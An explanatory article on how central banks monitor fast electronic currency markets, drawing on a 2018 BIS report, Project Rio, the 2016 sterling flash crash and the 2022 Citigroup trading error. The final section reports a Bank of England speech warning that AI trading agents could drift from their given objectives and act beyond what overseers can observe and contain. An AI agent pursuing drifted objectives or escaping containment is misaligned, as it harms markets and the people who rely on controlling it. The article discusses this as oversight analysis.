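# Monitoring fast electronic markets, and what it suggests about real-time oversight of AI

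## What did the 2018 report study, and why are fast markets hard to watch?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), founded in 1930 and based in Basel, is a bank for central banks, 63 of which own it. In 1962, gold and currency experts from eight central banks began meeting there to oversee a joint scheme to steady the London gold price, according to BIS's *History*. The scheme ended in 1968, but the meetings continued, and in 2002 the group took the name Markets Committee. It now brings together senior officials from 27 central banks, and John Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York chairs it (BIS, 2026). The committee's work also includes groups of central bank staff who study one subject in depth and usually publish their findings, according to *About the Markets Committee*.

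The committee set up one of these groups in September 2017 to work out how changes in electronic trading affected central banks' ability to follow markets. Imène Rahmouni-Rousseau of the Bank of France and Rohan Churm of the Bank of England chaired the group. BIS published its report, *Monitoring of fast-paced electronic markets*, on 17 September 2018. Most of the report concerns currency trading, with some material on government bonds. Artificial intelligence comes up mainly in a one-page box on machine learning in trading.

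Central banks have two reasons to watch these markets. Many trade in them to carry out monetary policy or manage foreign currency reserves, and they need to know whether the market can absorb a large order before they place it. Even central banks that don't trade are responsible for financial stability, and sudden failures such as the jump in US government bond prices in October 2014 and the fall of sterling in October 2016 had made that responsibility seem urgent. The study group distinguished near-time monitoring, which yields results the same day or the next, from medium-term monitoring, which takes weeks to months.

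The BIS study group drew on structured interviews with market participants, a workshop in January 2018, a survey of 19 central banks about their aims, organisation and tools, and existing trading statistics. These are good sources on what central banks do and what traders think has changed, but not on whether monitoring works. The group did not measure whether a central bank with better data noticed trouble sooner, traded more cheaply or prevented anything. Its members were also describing their own employers' practices. In the press release, *Markets Committee analyses changes in fast-paced electronic markets* (2018), Jacqueline Loh, who chaired the Markets Committee at the time, spoke of "significant advances" in monitoring, but this was an insider's judgement and she gave no measure to support it.

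### Order books, spreads and liquidity

Spot currency trading is the exchange of one currency for another at the current price, for almost immediate delivery. It has no central exchange. Banks that act as dealers quote prices to clients and trade with one another. The only full count is the Triennial Central Bank Survey, held every three years. More than 1,100 banks and other dealers in 52 jurisdictions reported their trades for the 2025 survey (BIS, *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025*, 2025). Spot trading averaged $2.95 trillion a day in April 2025, up from $1.65 trillion in April 2016, the latest survey that the study group had (BIS data released in December 2025, analysed in Huang, Krohn and Sushko, *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage*, 2025). All currency trading, including contracts for later delivery, came to $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, which was an unusually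 busy month because of the US tariff announcements. Even so, the total has probably grown since. The trade journalist Colin Lambert estimated from surveys in seven financial centres that it passed $11 trillion a day in April 2026, although spot trading in those centres fell by 5% (*FX Volume Rises Again*, 2026).

Since the 1990s, dealers have done much of their trading with one another on two electronic platforms, EBS and Reuters Matching (now LSEG Matching), which the study group called primary venues. Each runs a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival.

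Suppose the order book for euros against dollars holds a bid to buy at $1.0999, an offer to sell 3 million euros at $1.1001 and an offer to sell 5 million more at $1.1003. The bid-offer spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, is $0.0002, so a trader who buys a million euros and immediately sells them back loses $200. A trader who wants 5 million buys 3 million at $1.1001 and 2 million at $1.1003, and pays $900 more than at the midpoint price of $1.1000. If the higher offer were at $1.1050 instead, the spread and the small trader's loss would be the same, but the order for 5 million would cost $10,300 more than at the midpoint. Liquidity, the ease of trading a given amount without moving the price, would have largely gone, and nobody looking only at the best bid and the best offer could tell.

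The study group defined a fast-paced electronic market as one where prices form mainly through electronic trading and fast algorithms place a sizeable share of the orders. It put no number on "mainly" or "sizeable". Spot trading in the major currencies qualifies, as do most futures and share markets and some government bond markets. The group concentrated on currencies because they matter directly to central banks' work and because currency markets were the most automated of those without a central exchange. Other dealer markets have often adopted the same technology some years later.

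### Faster trading in more places

From 2013 on, dealers executed more than 70% of spot trades electronically, and by the time of the report algorithms submitted an estimated 70% of the orders on EBS, a trading venue. EBS also began sending out prices more often, moving from every 100 milliseconds to every 20 in September 2016, and to every 5 for selected clients in February 2017.

The BIS study group measured the effect by taking quotes from sample periods before and after each change and sorting them by when they arrived in a repeating 100-millisecond cycle. The quotes came in pulses, whereas they should have spread evenly over the cycle if the feed had made no difference to traders. The pattern also shifted when EBS changed its interval. A fainter version of the same pulse appeared in euro futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which had no part in the change. So a technical adjustment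 at one venue altered behaviour at another within milliseconds, and someone watching only the futures would not have known why.

The electronic share has hardly changed since. Lambert (2025), in *A More Electronic FX Market*, read it from the 2025 survey's charts as 71% of spot trading, slightly lower than in 2022. Market data, however, has been getting faster. Lambert (2023), in *EBS to Speed Up Market Data*, reported plans for new EBS channels with prices every millisecond. CME Group, the American exchange company that now owns EBS, set their launch for 28 January 2024 in its *EBS Market on CME Globex Notice* (2023). CME Group (2026) also announced that the interval between updates on one of the slower feeds would fall from 20 milliseconds to 5 from 28 June 2026. When prices can update a thousand times a second, only software can follow the market in real time.

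Meanwhile, trading has spread across more platforms. Clients wanted dealers to compete for their orders and wanted to trade without moving the price, so new platforms opened to serve them. Dealers also had reason to leave the primary venues, because very fast firms had arrived there between 2009 and 2012 and made money by trading against a dealer's quote just before the dealer could update it. In 2013 several large banks backed a new platform, ParFX, which delayed each order by a random few milliseconds to reduce that advantage, and other venues later added their own delays. Much trading moved to single-bank platforms, where one dealer streams prices to its own clients. The study group described some of these as opaque by design, since outsiders can't see the quotes or the trades, and two clients may get different prices at the same moment.

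Huang and colleagues report that by 2025 a client could choose among more than 15 platforms with several dealers each, and could also connect directly to over a dozen non-bank firms. According to Lambert, the share of all currency trading on anonymous venues, which include the order books of both primary venues, fell from 21% in 2019 to 10% in 2025.

This loss may matter less to a watcher than the figures suggest. The study group gathered evidence that the primary venues still led in setting prices. Quotes there are firm and visible to every participant, and dealers who hedge there bring information from their clients' trades. Trading had also tended to return to these venues in times of stress. A central bank that took only those two feeds would therefore see a small part of the trading but a much larger part of what moves the price. The group still warned that anyone who cannot watch every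 venue may miss key evidence. In the turbulence of April 2025, trading returned to the primary venues only modestly.

Orders can be misleading even on a venue that the watcher can see. A fund that wants to buy 100 million euros often uses an algorithm to split the order into many small purchases, spread over time and perhaps over several venues, so that no single trade reveals a large buyer. Chris Salmon, then the Bank of England's executive director for markets, explained in a 2017 speech, *Keeping Up With Fast Markets*, that traders conceal their intentions because faster firms would otherwise move the price against them. He accepted that high-speed trading had made small trades cheaper on average. But concealment that makes sense for each trader could, in aggregate, make it harder for prices to form properly. It also weakens an old source of information for central banks, which used to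 call human dealers to ask what was going on. Those dealers now see fewer of the orders that drive the price from minute to minute.

Offers to trade can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the market look deeper than it is. A dealer prepared to sell 10 million euros may post that offer on five venues at once, so anyone who adds up the order books counts 50 million. As soon as one venue fills the offer, the dealer's software withdraws the other four. The study group called this a "liquidity mirage". It is most dangerous when many people want to trade at the same time, because they have all been counting the same 10 million.

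April 2025 tested the fear that liquidity would vanish. In a box within the article by Huang and colleagues, Krohn, Schrimpf and Sushko compared that month with the preceding quarter and found that volatility had risen markedly while spreads held up well. They concluded that liquidity had not vanished. That seems right for the month as a whole. But they compared monthly median spreads, which a liquidity gap of a few minutes would barely change, so they could easily have missed brief failures like those that worried central banks in 2014 and 2016.

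### Large banks, trading firms and hidden clients

Over the same years, the supply of liquidity became concentrated in fewer banks. A single-bank platform cost roughly $100–150 million to build when such platforms were new, and the few banks that could afford one gained an advantage. Many others stopped taking risk themselves and became agents that pass client orders to the big dealers, or left the business.

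Large dealers have an advantage because they can match clients' trades against each other on their own books. If one client sells a dealer 20 million euros and another buys 15 million a minute later, the dealer can hedge only the remaining 5 million in the open market. This is called internalisation, and the 15 million never appears on any public venue. The BIS study group reported that dealers internalised around half of spot volume in the largest trading centres. Huang and colleagues found that the figure in the main centres was above 80% in 2025. Comparing the two gives only a rough guide to the increase, because BIS expressed the earlier figure as a share of spot volume and the later one as a share of customer trades. Lambert gives a more consistent series from the later surveys, in which the rate rose between 2019 and 2025 from 78% to about 85% in London and New York, and from 55% to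 80% in Hong Kong and Singapore.

This makes the market harder to monitor, but may also help it work. When a dealer absorbs a client's order internally, the order puts less pressure on the price, and Huang and colleagues think this probably helped keep trading orderly in April 2025. The 2018 study group also suggested that trades on the primary venues may carry more information than before, because dealers send only the orders they could not match themselves. If both points hold, a central bank that pushed for every client trade to be visible immediately could harm the market it was trying to protect.

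Principal trading firms were a newer kind of supplier operating alongside the banks. They are non-bank companies that trade for their own account, often at high speed. They accounted for roughly half of trading in US shares and in the most recently issued US government bonds, and the largest each traded tens of billions of dollars a day in currencies. Some had moved from anonymous trading to quoting prices directly to clients. The study group did not settle how much risk these firms would bear in bad times, and it could not confidently establish their size in the currency market because most did not publish their volumes. BIS's *2025 Triennial Central Bank Survey* (2025) puts hedge funds and proprietary trading firms together at 8% of all currency trading, and its detailed tables imply about 12% of spot trading, but neither figure separates the two kinds of firm.

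Prime brokerage makes it even harder to know who is trading. A prime broker is a bank that lets a client trade with many other banks on its credit and settle all the trades with it alone. On an electronic venue, the other party to a trade sees the prime broker but not the fund or trading firm behind the order. Principal trading firms that made markets in currencies relied almost entirely on this arrangement. In April 2025, dealers reported about $1.28 trillion of prime-brokered spot trades a day, or 43% of the spot total, according to preliminary BIS figures. The records of who these clients are sit with the small number of banks that can afford to offer the service.

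### More data than anyone can use, at a price

The volume of data makes electronic trading hard to monitor, even though almost everything is recorded. According to the BIS study group, one large bank's electronic trading desk produced around a billion currency quotes a day, or more than eleven thousand a second around the clock. Storing that data, cleaning it and matching it with records from other venues takes money and specialist staff.

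The venues sold the data they recorded. *EBS's Super-Fast Data Feed Now Pumps Out Price Updates at 5ms Intervals* (Abdel-Qader, 2017) reported that EBS charged $50,000 a month for its fast feed. To get the 5-millisecond version, a client also had to act as a market-maker for at least 40% of its weekly volume on the platform, according to FX Markets' *EBS speeds up Live Ultra data feed to 5ms*. An institution that mainly wanted to watch the market could not have met that condition, so it would have needed an exception from the venue.

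Some countries have a consolidated tape for shares, a single running record of trades scattered across all venues. Currencies had none in 2018. Attempts to build one had been difficult because some firms could not share their data for compliance reasons and others made their living by selling it. Without a tape, people may disagree after a violent price move about how low the price went, and a client's order or a derivatives contract may depend on whether the market touched a particular level.

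A partial tape has existed since 27 April 2026, when CME Group launched a service that publishes a combined reference price for ten currency pairs about every 250 milliseconds, according to its *CME FX Tape Plus Over WebSocket API* (2026). On its marketing page, *FX Tape+*, the company recommends the service to central banks for market oversight. The price uses data from four marketplaces, including EBS, all run by CME Group. It excludes LSEG Matching, single-bank platforms, and the client trades that dealers match on their own books.

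## What data and tools does a central bank need to follow such a market?

A central bank can't buy, store and study all the data that fast markets produce, so it has to start from what it needs to know and how soon. BIS sorted these needs by deadline. In near-time monitoring, where answers are due by the next day at most, the central bank has to establish what is moving the price, whether the market is liquid enough to trade in, and where, when and how to trade with the least effect on the price. A central bank that monitors only for financial stability mainly looks for signs of stress, while one that manages its exchange rate or is buying bonds on a large scale cares most about when to enter the market.

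The triennial survey is the best source for medium-term monitoring of slow changes, such as the movement of trading from one kind of venue to another. Between editions, central banks can use half-yearly surveys by regional industry committees and figures from CLS, which settles currency trades.

The rest of medium-term monitoring is reconstructing past failures, which usually requires several kinds of data. For example, when sterling fell suddenly in October 2016, futures trading and dealers' hedging of options may have made the fall worse. An investigator with only spot prices would have missed that. A central bank that already records order books for daily monitoring can start such an investigation sooner.

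### Conditions, drivers and impact

BIS divided near-time monitoring into three areas: market conditions, market drivers and market impact.

To judge how well the market is working, a central bank needs very high-frequency data from the order books of the primary venues, sampled every millisecond or recorded change by change. The best bid and offer are enough to calculate the spread, but measuring depth, the amount available at and beyond the best price, also requires the rest of the book. BIS also suggested collecting data on currency futures from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, because dealers often use them as a second reference when they quote spot prices. Futures data would also help with US government bonds, which trade partly on cash platforms and partly as futures.

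Data on market drivers can be slower but must be broader, because they are used to find out who is trading and why. Useful sources include customer flows (purchases and sales broken down by type or location of client), economic news and reports of derivatives trades. The BIS wanted hourly customer flows for near-time work, but listed daily or weekly figures for studying past events.

Options matter because dealers hedge them by trading the currency itself. If dealers have mostly bought options, hedging leads them to sell when the price rises and buy when it falls, which steadies the price. If they have mostly sold options, they must buy into a rise and sell into a fall, which pushes the price further. A central bank that knows which position dealers are in can better judge whether a small move is likely to grow. Talking to traders also helps. The bank may see in its data that asset managers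 in London were selling, and learn from a dealer that one fund was closing a losing position.

Market impact is the effect of a central bank's own trades on the price. To measure it, the bank needs exact records of when it traded, how much and at what price. Suppose it buys 200 million euros when the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best offer, is $1.0500, and pays $1.0506 on average. The purchase costs $120,000 more than it would have at the mid-price. If the price falls back within half a minute, the bank probably bought faster than the market could easily supply. If the price stays up, the cause is harder to establish, because the price might have risen anyway. The bank has to average over many trades to separate its own effect from other causes. Private investors do similar work, called transaction cost analysis. BIS's contacts estimated that firms managing about 75% of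 the asset management industry's money used some form of it, compared with only 20–30% of corporate trading.

### Calculating the main indicators

In an invented order book for euros against dollars, the best bid is $1.0499 and the best offer is $1.0501, so the mid-price is $1.0500 and the spread is $0.0002. To compare spreads across currencies, analysts usually divide the spread by the mid-price and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. Here that gives 0.0002 ÷ 1.0500, or about 1.9 basis points.

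To take account of depth as well, BIS calculated the average price of buying 5 million euros at once, working up through the offers until the order was complete. Suppose the invented book holds these offers:

| Offer price | Euros bought | Cost above the mid-price |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0501 | 2 million | $200 |
| $1.0502 | 2 million | $400 |
| $1.0504 | 1 million | $400 |
| **Average $1.0502** | **5 million** | **$1,000** |

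The buyer pays $0.0002 per euro above the mid-price, which is again about 1.9 basis points. This matches the spread only by coincidence, because the spread covers both a purchase and a sale, while this figure covers just the purchase. Someone buying 2 million euros or less would have paid half as much per euro above the mid-price. BIS calculated the cost of selling in the same way and added it to the cost of buying. It then measured how much the total varied from one update to the next, as a sign of how stable the book was.

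Price impact is the distance that trades move the price. A common measure is Kyle's lambda, named after the economist Albert Kyle, which comes from fitting the equation

Δp = λq + ε

to many short intervals. Δp is the change in price during an interval, q is the amount bought minus the amount sold, and ε is the part of the price change that trading does not explain. If net purchases of 20 million euros typically go with a rise of 2 basis points, λ is 0.1 basis points per million. A rising λ means that the same order now moves the price further. BIS also looked at the price ten seconds after each trade. In a resilient market, new offers quickly replace the ones that a buyer has taken, so the effect of the trade is small by then.

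Order-flow imbalance is purchases minus sales. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so analysts classify it by which side started it. A trade is a purchase if the buyer accepted a standing offer, and a sale if the seller accepted a standing bid. With 130 purchases and 70 sales, the imbalance is 60 trades on the buying side. The calculation works only if the venue's data record which side started each trade. The imbalance shows the direction of buying or selling pressure but not the reason for it, since an exporter and a speculator can produce the same imbalance.

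### The euro's jump on 29 December 2016

Shortly after 23:39:30 UTC on 29 December 2016, early in the Asian trading day, the euro rose almost 2% against the dollar within seconds and reached $1.0700. No economic news explained the rise. The BIS used the episode to show how much these indicators can add to a price chart.

The order book on EBS, ten price levels deep on each side, showed how the jump developed. After 23:39 several buy orders went through, and standing orders then quickly disappeared from both sides of the book. By 23:40 there had been almost 200 trades, and turnover was well above average for that time of day. Dealers' orders began to return only several minutes later, when the price had dropped well below its peak. Even then the book was sparse and spreads were wide. BIS concluded that very aggressive buying had probably caused the jump. It did not identify the buyer or the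 motive, and order-book data alone could not have revealed either.

BIS also averaged the indicators over the whole Asian session, from 23:00 to 6:00 UTC. The spread averaged 2.39 basis points, and buying 5 million euros cost 1.94 basis points above the mid-price. These figures look alarming only when compared with earlier ones. The spread was more than twice its usual size, and the liquidity indicators were close to their 95% quantile for the past year, the level they had stayed below in 95% of sessions. The spread was only half a basis point wider than in the invented book above, so by the same standard that book would also have been unusually expensive to trade in.

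A central bank has to compare trading conditions with those at the same hours on other days. Trading in euros is thinner and tends to cost more in the Asian session than during the European day, so a baseline drawn from all 24 hours could make an ordinary night look like trouble.

Even with the right baseline, these session averages would have made a poor alarm. They were complete only at 6:00, more than six hours after the jump, and a disturbance of a few minutes has a limited effect on a seven-hour average. An alarm set at the 95% quantile would, by definition, go off about 13 times in a year of 260 sessions, and a central bank would have to watch several such indicators. BIS chose a night it already knew was abnormal, so the example doesn't show how many harmless nights would have looked equally bad. The live order book was much more useful, since anyone watching it could have seen the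 offers disappear.

### Gaps in European data

European law seemed to offer central banks a much richer source of data. MiFID II, a package of EU market rules that took effect in January 2018, and its companion regulation created two sets of reports. Firms and venues publish prices and volumes in near real time. Regulators also receive a confidential record by the next day, with details such as the client behind each trade. Those records could help answer the question that the order book left open in December 2016.

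They would not have helped in that case, however, because the rules leave out spot currency trading. BIS thought the data could be useful only for bonds and currency derivatives, and it found serious problems there too. Exemptions for very large trades and rarely traded instruments, meant to protect traders from too much exposure, prevented accurate analysis within the day. The confidential records also had no central store, as the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, only passed them between national regulators. A central bank that wanted the full set needed every national regulator's approval and then had to combine the data itself.

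Consolidated tapes are starting to bring the public data together. On 27 July 2026 ESMA (2026) authorised EuroCTP to run the tape for shares and exchange-traded funds, and gave it until 30 September to finish its preparations. Regulators and academics will get the data free. The bond tape is further behind. ESMA (2026) says it chose fairCT as the provider in 2025, and Financial News' *EU bond tape might not launch until 2027* reported that the British firm behind fairCT was aiming to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. Analist.be's *Transparent Markets Europe geselecteerd als EU Consolidated Tape Provider voor OTC-derivaten* reported that Transparent Markets Europe had been selected in July 2026 to run the tape for derivatives traded outside exchanges, but still needed authorisation.

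None of these tapes covers spot currency trading, which remains the largest gap in currency monitoring. They also contain only public data, without the identities of clients. ESMA has a separate plan to merge three of the regimes under which firms report to regulators, but critics expect little benefit (Wilkes, 2026, *Report once*).

Britain's experience suggests that exemptions from real-time reporting can matter as much as technology. The UK launched its own bond tape in June 2026. According to the FCA's *Investors get real-time view of UK bond market activity* (2026), changes to the reporting rules raised the share of corporate bond trades reported in real time from under 5% to over 75%. Under the old rules, a tape would have missed nearly all of those trades as they happened.

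### Project Rio

For spot currencies, central banks had to build their own tools. Commercial products existed, but they mostly served firms that trade by algorithm or make markets, and suited central banks less well. The BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, worked with the Swiss National Bank on a live monitoring system. A small team built it over two and a half years, and BIS's *Project Rio* (2025) explains how it works.

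Rio takes live data from the two primary venues, EBS and LSEG Matching. A commercial service combines the feeds, puts them in one format and gives them consistent timestamps. Because of this service, Rio's team did not have to rewrite its own software when both venues changed their systems during development.

The venues send only the changes to the order book, such as one offer disappearing or another growing, rather than the whole book each time. Rio rebuilds the book from these changes, discarding minor ones to keep the volume of data manageable. Separate programs then use the rebuilt book to calculate spreads, depth, trade counts and volatility. Some use consecutive blocks of time, such as successive five-minute periods, while others use overlapping blocks, which give more frequent updates and smooth out odd readings. Results often reach the analyst's screen in under two seconds, although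 the more complex measures update only once a minute. Rio produced four terabytes of data in 24 months.

Two seconds is fast for a person, but a feed that updates every 5 milliseconds sends 400 updates in that time. In a case like December 2016, an analyst using Rio might have seen the offers vanish while the price was still rising or just after it peaked.

Rio's charts and gauges also compare each reading with the previous four weeks, allowing for the time of day, so an analyst can see at once whether a spread of 2.4 basis points is ordinary for that hour. But four weeks contain only about 20 trading days, which is very little evidence about rare conditions. After a turbulent month, turbulence will look normal, and a slow decline in liquidity could go unnoticed because the baseline declines with it. The one-year baseline that BIS used for December 2016 is less prone to these problems but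 slower to adjust when the market really has changed, so a careful central bank would probably want both.

The team later worked with Brazil's central bank to add futures on the Brazilian real. This required adapting Rio to fixed trading hours, the switch from an expiring contract to the next one, and two contract sizes, $50,000 and $10,000. This is some evidence that the design can cover other markets, but also that each new market requires its own adaptations.

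Nine central banks tried Rio for several months. Users gave it an average satisfaction rating of 82% across data access, historical analysis, real-time analytics, charts and customisation. They found it intuitive and said it fitted easily into their work. In separate interviews, senior managers complained that market data was expensive and that technology upgrades could take a long time. They liked the idea of subscribing to a service through a web browser.

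This is good evidence that Rio is pleasant and convenient to use, but weak evidence that it helps anyone detect a failure. The BIS web page *Project Rio* says that users can spot dislocations and liquidity problems "as they occur", but a satisfaction rating can't confirm that. Seven central banks had also helped design the dashboard, so some of the pilot's users may have been rating features they had asked for. A better test would be to replay recorded data from known failures and from ordinary days, without telling the analysts which was which, and count how many failures they caught, how quickly, and how often they raised a false alarm. Rio keeps a complete history of its data, so such a test should be feasible.

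Even an improved dashboard could not show the trades that dealers match on their own books. BIS justified the choice of the two feeds partly by arguing that dealers find this matching harder in volatile markets and so trade more on the primary venues. But trading returned to those venues only modestly in April 2025, which makes the argument less reassuring.

### Forecasting stress with machine learning

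BIS researchers have also tried to predict market stress before it appears in an order book. In *Predicting Financial Market Stress with Machine Learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built indicators of conditions in the US markets for government bonds, currencies and short-term funding. They used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast the range of likely future conditions, including the worst ones. On a standard measure, their forecast errors were up to 27% smaller than those of a simple model that extrapolates from each indicator's own past. The improvement was greatest for forecasts three to twelve months ahead.

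Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower problem in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring Financial Markets*, the gap between the cost of exchanging euros for yen directly and the cost of going through dollars. Traders normally profit from any such gap until it disappears, so a lasting one is a sign that the market is not working properly. The researchers trained a neural network to forecast these gaps 60 business days ahead and to show which variables were driving each forecast. They then used those variables to prompt a language model to search for possible causes of stress.

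These methods suit medium-term monitoring. An improvement of 27% over a simple benchmark is substantial, but it does not show how often a warning would be right, which a central bank would need to know before acting on one. Forecasts over months could help it decide when to watch more closely or hold more staff in reserve, but they can't identify the night on which a few large orders will empty the order book.

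## Can anyone who sees a market failure in real time stop it?

Someone who sees a market failure in real time may still be unable to stop it. The monitoring that BIS studied in 2018 supports decisions that take minutes at best and often months. A flash event is a very large price move that happens and partly reverses within minutes, with no news to explain its size. It can be over before anyone has made a decision. A central bank that watches an order book also has no power to cancel other people's orders. Its quickest response would be to trade against the move, without knowing whether the move was a mistake.

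Only automatic controls act fast enough to stop a market failure, and someone has to set them beforehand. Some limit what a single firm can send to the market, and others pause trading on a whole venue. Both kinds have a mixed record in real failures.

### Sterling on 7 October 2016

Sterling began to fall against the dollar at 12:07 a.m. London time, early in the Asian trading day. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) reports that it fell nearly 10% within around 40 seconds, then recovered most of the loss over the next ten minutes. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) puts the fall at about 9%.

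Noss and colleagues, who worked at the Bank of England and its supervisory arm, followed the order book on the Reuters platform second by second. A minute before the fall, the ten price levels nearest the market held £60 million of orders. At 00:07:00 offers to sell began to outweigh bids, and trades followed in quick succession at lower and lower prices. By 00:07:17 there were almost no bids left. The book refilled after about half a minute, then thinned badly again, and its depth only began to return around 00:09:30.

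The order book went from its first visible imbalance to almost empty in 17 seconds. Even with a tool as fast as Project Rio, an analyst already looking at the right chart would have had about 15 seconds to interpret it, find someone with authority and act.

BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) attributed the event to a combination of factors and gave a lot of weight to the time of day. Options dealers were selling sterling to hedge. As sterling dropped, stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, added to the selling. Staff on duty at that hour also seem to have known less about which algorithms suited the conditions.

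Noss and colleagues estimated from the past relationship between orders and prices that the observed sales should have lowered sterling by between 1.03% and 2.87%. Sterling fell 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which is within that range, but the total fall was several times larger. Something besides the volume of selling must therefore have contributed, most likely a shortage of buyers.

BIS took 14 weeks to publish its analysis. Twenty months after the event, the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) added evidence that investment banks and other dealers had made the crash worse by withdrawing from the market. Lessons from the inquiry went into the FX Global Code, a code of conduct for currency trading. They may help in a later event, but they could not help anyone who sold at the bottom of this one.

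### How a circuit breaker works, and what it can break

Another possible cause was an automatic pause in sterling futures trading while sterling was falling. The pause came from a circuit breaker, a safeguard that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast.

CME Group (2025) describes how such rules work on its futures exchange. The exchange sets a band around its estimate of a contract's fair value and moves the band with the market. For crude oil the band was $0.50 on either side, so with fair value at $70 the exchange would refuse a bid above $70.50 or an offer below $69.50. The exchange also stops matching orders for five seconds if the oil price moves by $0.50 within a millisecond or by $1.50 within a second. Traders can still enter orders during the pause, which gives new bids time to arrive before trading resumes. The exchange can pause any number of times.

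Pausing futures trading protects traders on the exchange, but it leaves spot dealers without one of their reference prices, and cautious dealers respond by quoting worse prices or none at all. A pause that steadied the futures market could therefore have removed buyers from the much larger spot market when they were most needed.

Nobody has shown how much this mattered in 2016. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, the working paper behind the post by Noss and colleagues, reports that the unexplained part of the fall is consistent with the pause having made things worse, but equally consistent with dealers withdrawing for other reasons. Noss and colleagues said they found it difficult to weigh the explanations.

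An accident in 2025 gave better evidence that spot dealers depend on futures. On 28 November, a cooling failure at a Chicago data centre shut down CME Group's futures exchange and EBS, a primary spot venue. According to Risk.net's *CME outage sparks FX soul search*, currency futures are only about 2% of spot and forward trading, yet spreads on the affected currency pairs widened to two to four times their normal size. Risk.net also reported, in *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*, that at least one non-bank dealer stopped quoting. A Swiss National Bank analysis, covered in a news story on Stockopedia, found that euro-dollar spreads grew by three to eight times. But the outage lasted roughly 11 hours and also shut down EBS, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a pause of a few seconds in futures alone.

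### Limits on a single firm

Market access controls can block an order before it leaves the firm. Suppose a firm's software checks that each order is for no more than €10 million, that its price is within 0.5% of the market price, and that purchases total no more than €200 million an hour. A faulty algorithm starts placing 20 buy orders a second, each for €5 million. Every order passes the first two checks. After two seconds and 40 orders, the total reaches €200 million and the software blocks the rest. Without the hourly limit, the firm would have bought €6 billion in a minute.

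A trader's mistake at Citigroup's London business tested controls like these on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, and created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one and displayed the basket's value as minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected to see.

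Citigroup had hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and soft blocks, which they could dismiss. At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings of both kinds, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's banking supervisor, reports that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion.

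| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Exchanges completed sales | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket was sold. The blocks and suspensions helped limit the sales, as did the algorithm carrying out the order, which split them into small pieces for the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it almost £62 million in total.

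Monitoring failed even though the data arrived almost instantly. Within six seconds of the first orders, 284 alerts about their size appeared on a screen. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave. The team covering for it was calling trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling, and did not pass the alerts on. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

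The trader stopped the sales. At 09:07 the trader noticed that a risk system showed a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. The market had fallen well before then, but the case shows that a person can stop an automated failure if it is slow enough. Unlike the monitoring teams, the trader knew what the position should have been and had direct access to the order.

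The decisive failures dated from years earlier. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London, where it would have cancelled every order. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that limit from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and never reviewed it. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on baskets, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5%. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, which suggests that a supervisor can see a weakness for years without getting it fixed in time.

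### When nobody can predict the model

The algorithm in the Citigroup case did what its designers intended. This is much harder to check for the models BIS discussed in its box on machine learning. By 2018 one bank was using decision trees to forecast the direction of orders over the next 20 or more price changes. Others in the industry had used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find ways to trade with less effect on the price. Most such work was in share trading and had barely begun in currency trading.

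Firms normally test whether a trading model behaves as they expect before they use it. This validation is difficult when nobody can easily analyse how the model reaches its outputs. Some firms told the study group that, for this reason, they needed to rely less on validation and more on controls separate from the model. Market access controls can act as kill switches that cut a system off completely, but firms usually apply them in steps, with limits on price, total volume and the number, size and duplication of orders.

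A limit on order size works equally well whether a person, a simple rule or a neural network chose the order, so a firm can cap the damage a model can do without understanding the model.

BIS also warned that firms using similar algorithms could start to behave like a herd, and separate controls do much less to prevent that. Suppose 20 firms each let their models sell up to €50 million in a minute. If all the models react to the same signal, they could together sell €1 billion in that minute without any firm exceeding its limit.

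Eight years later, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, took up this problem for AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal with little human direction. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same trigger, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. She wanted to know whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what agents do. She thought that relying on a human in the loop, a person who approves each action before it takes effect, was unlikely to be realistic for everything agents do.

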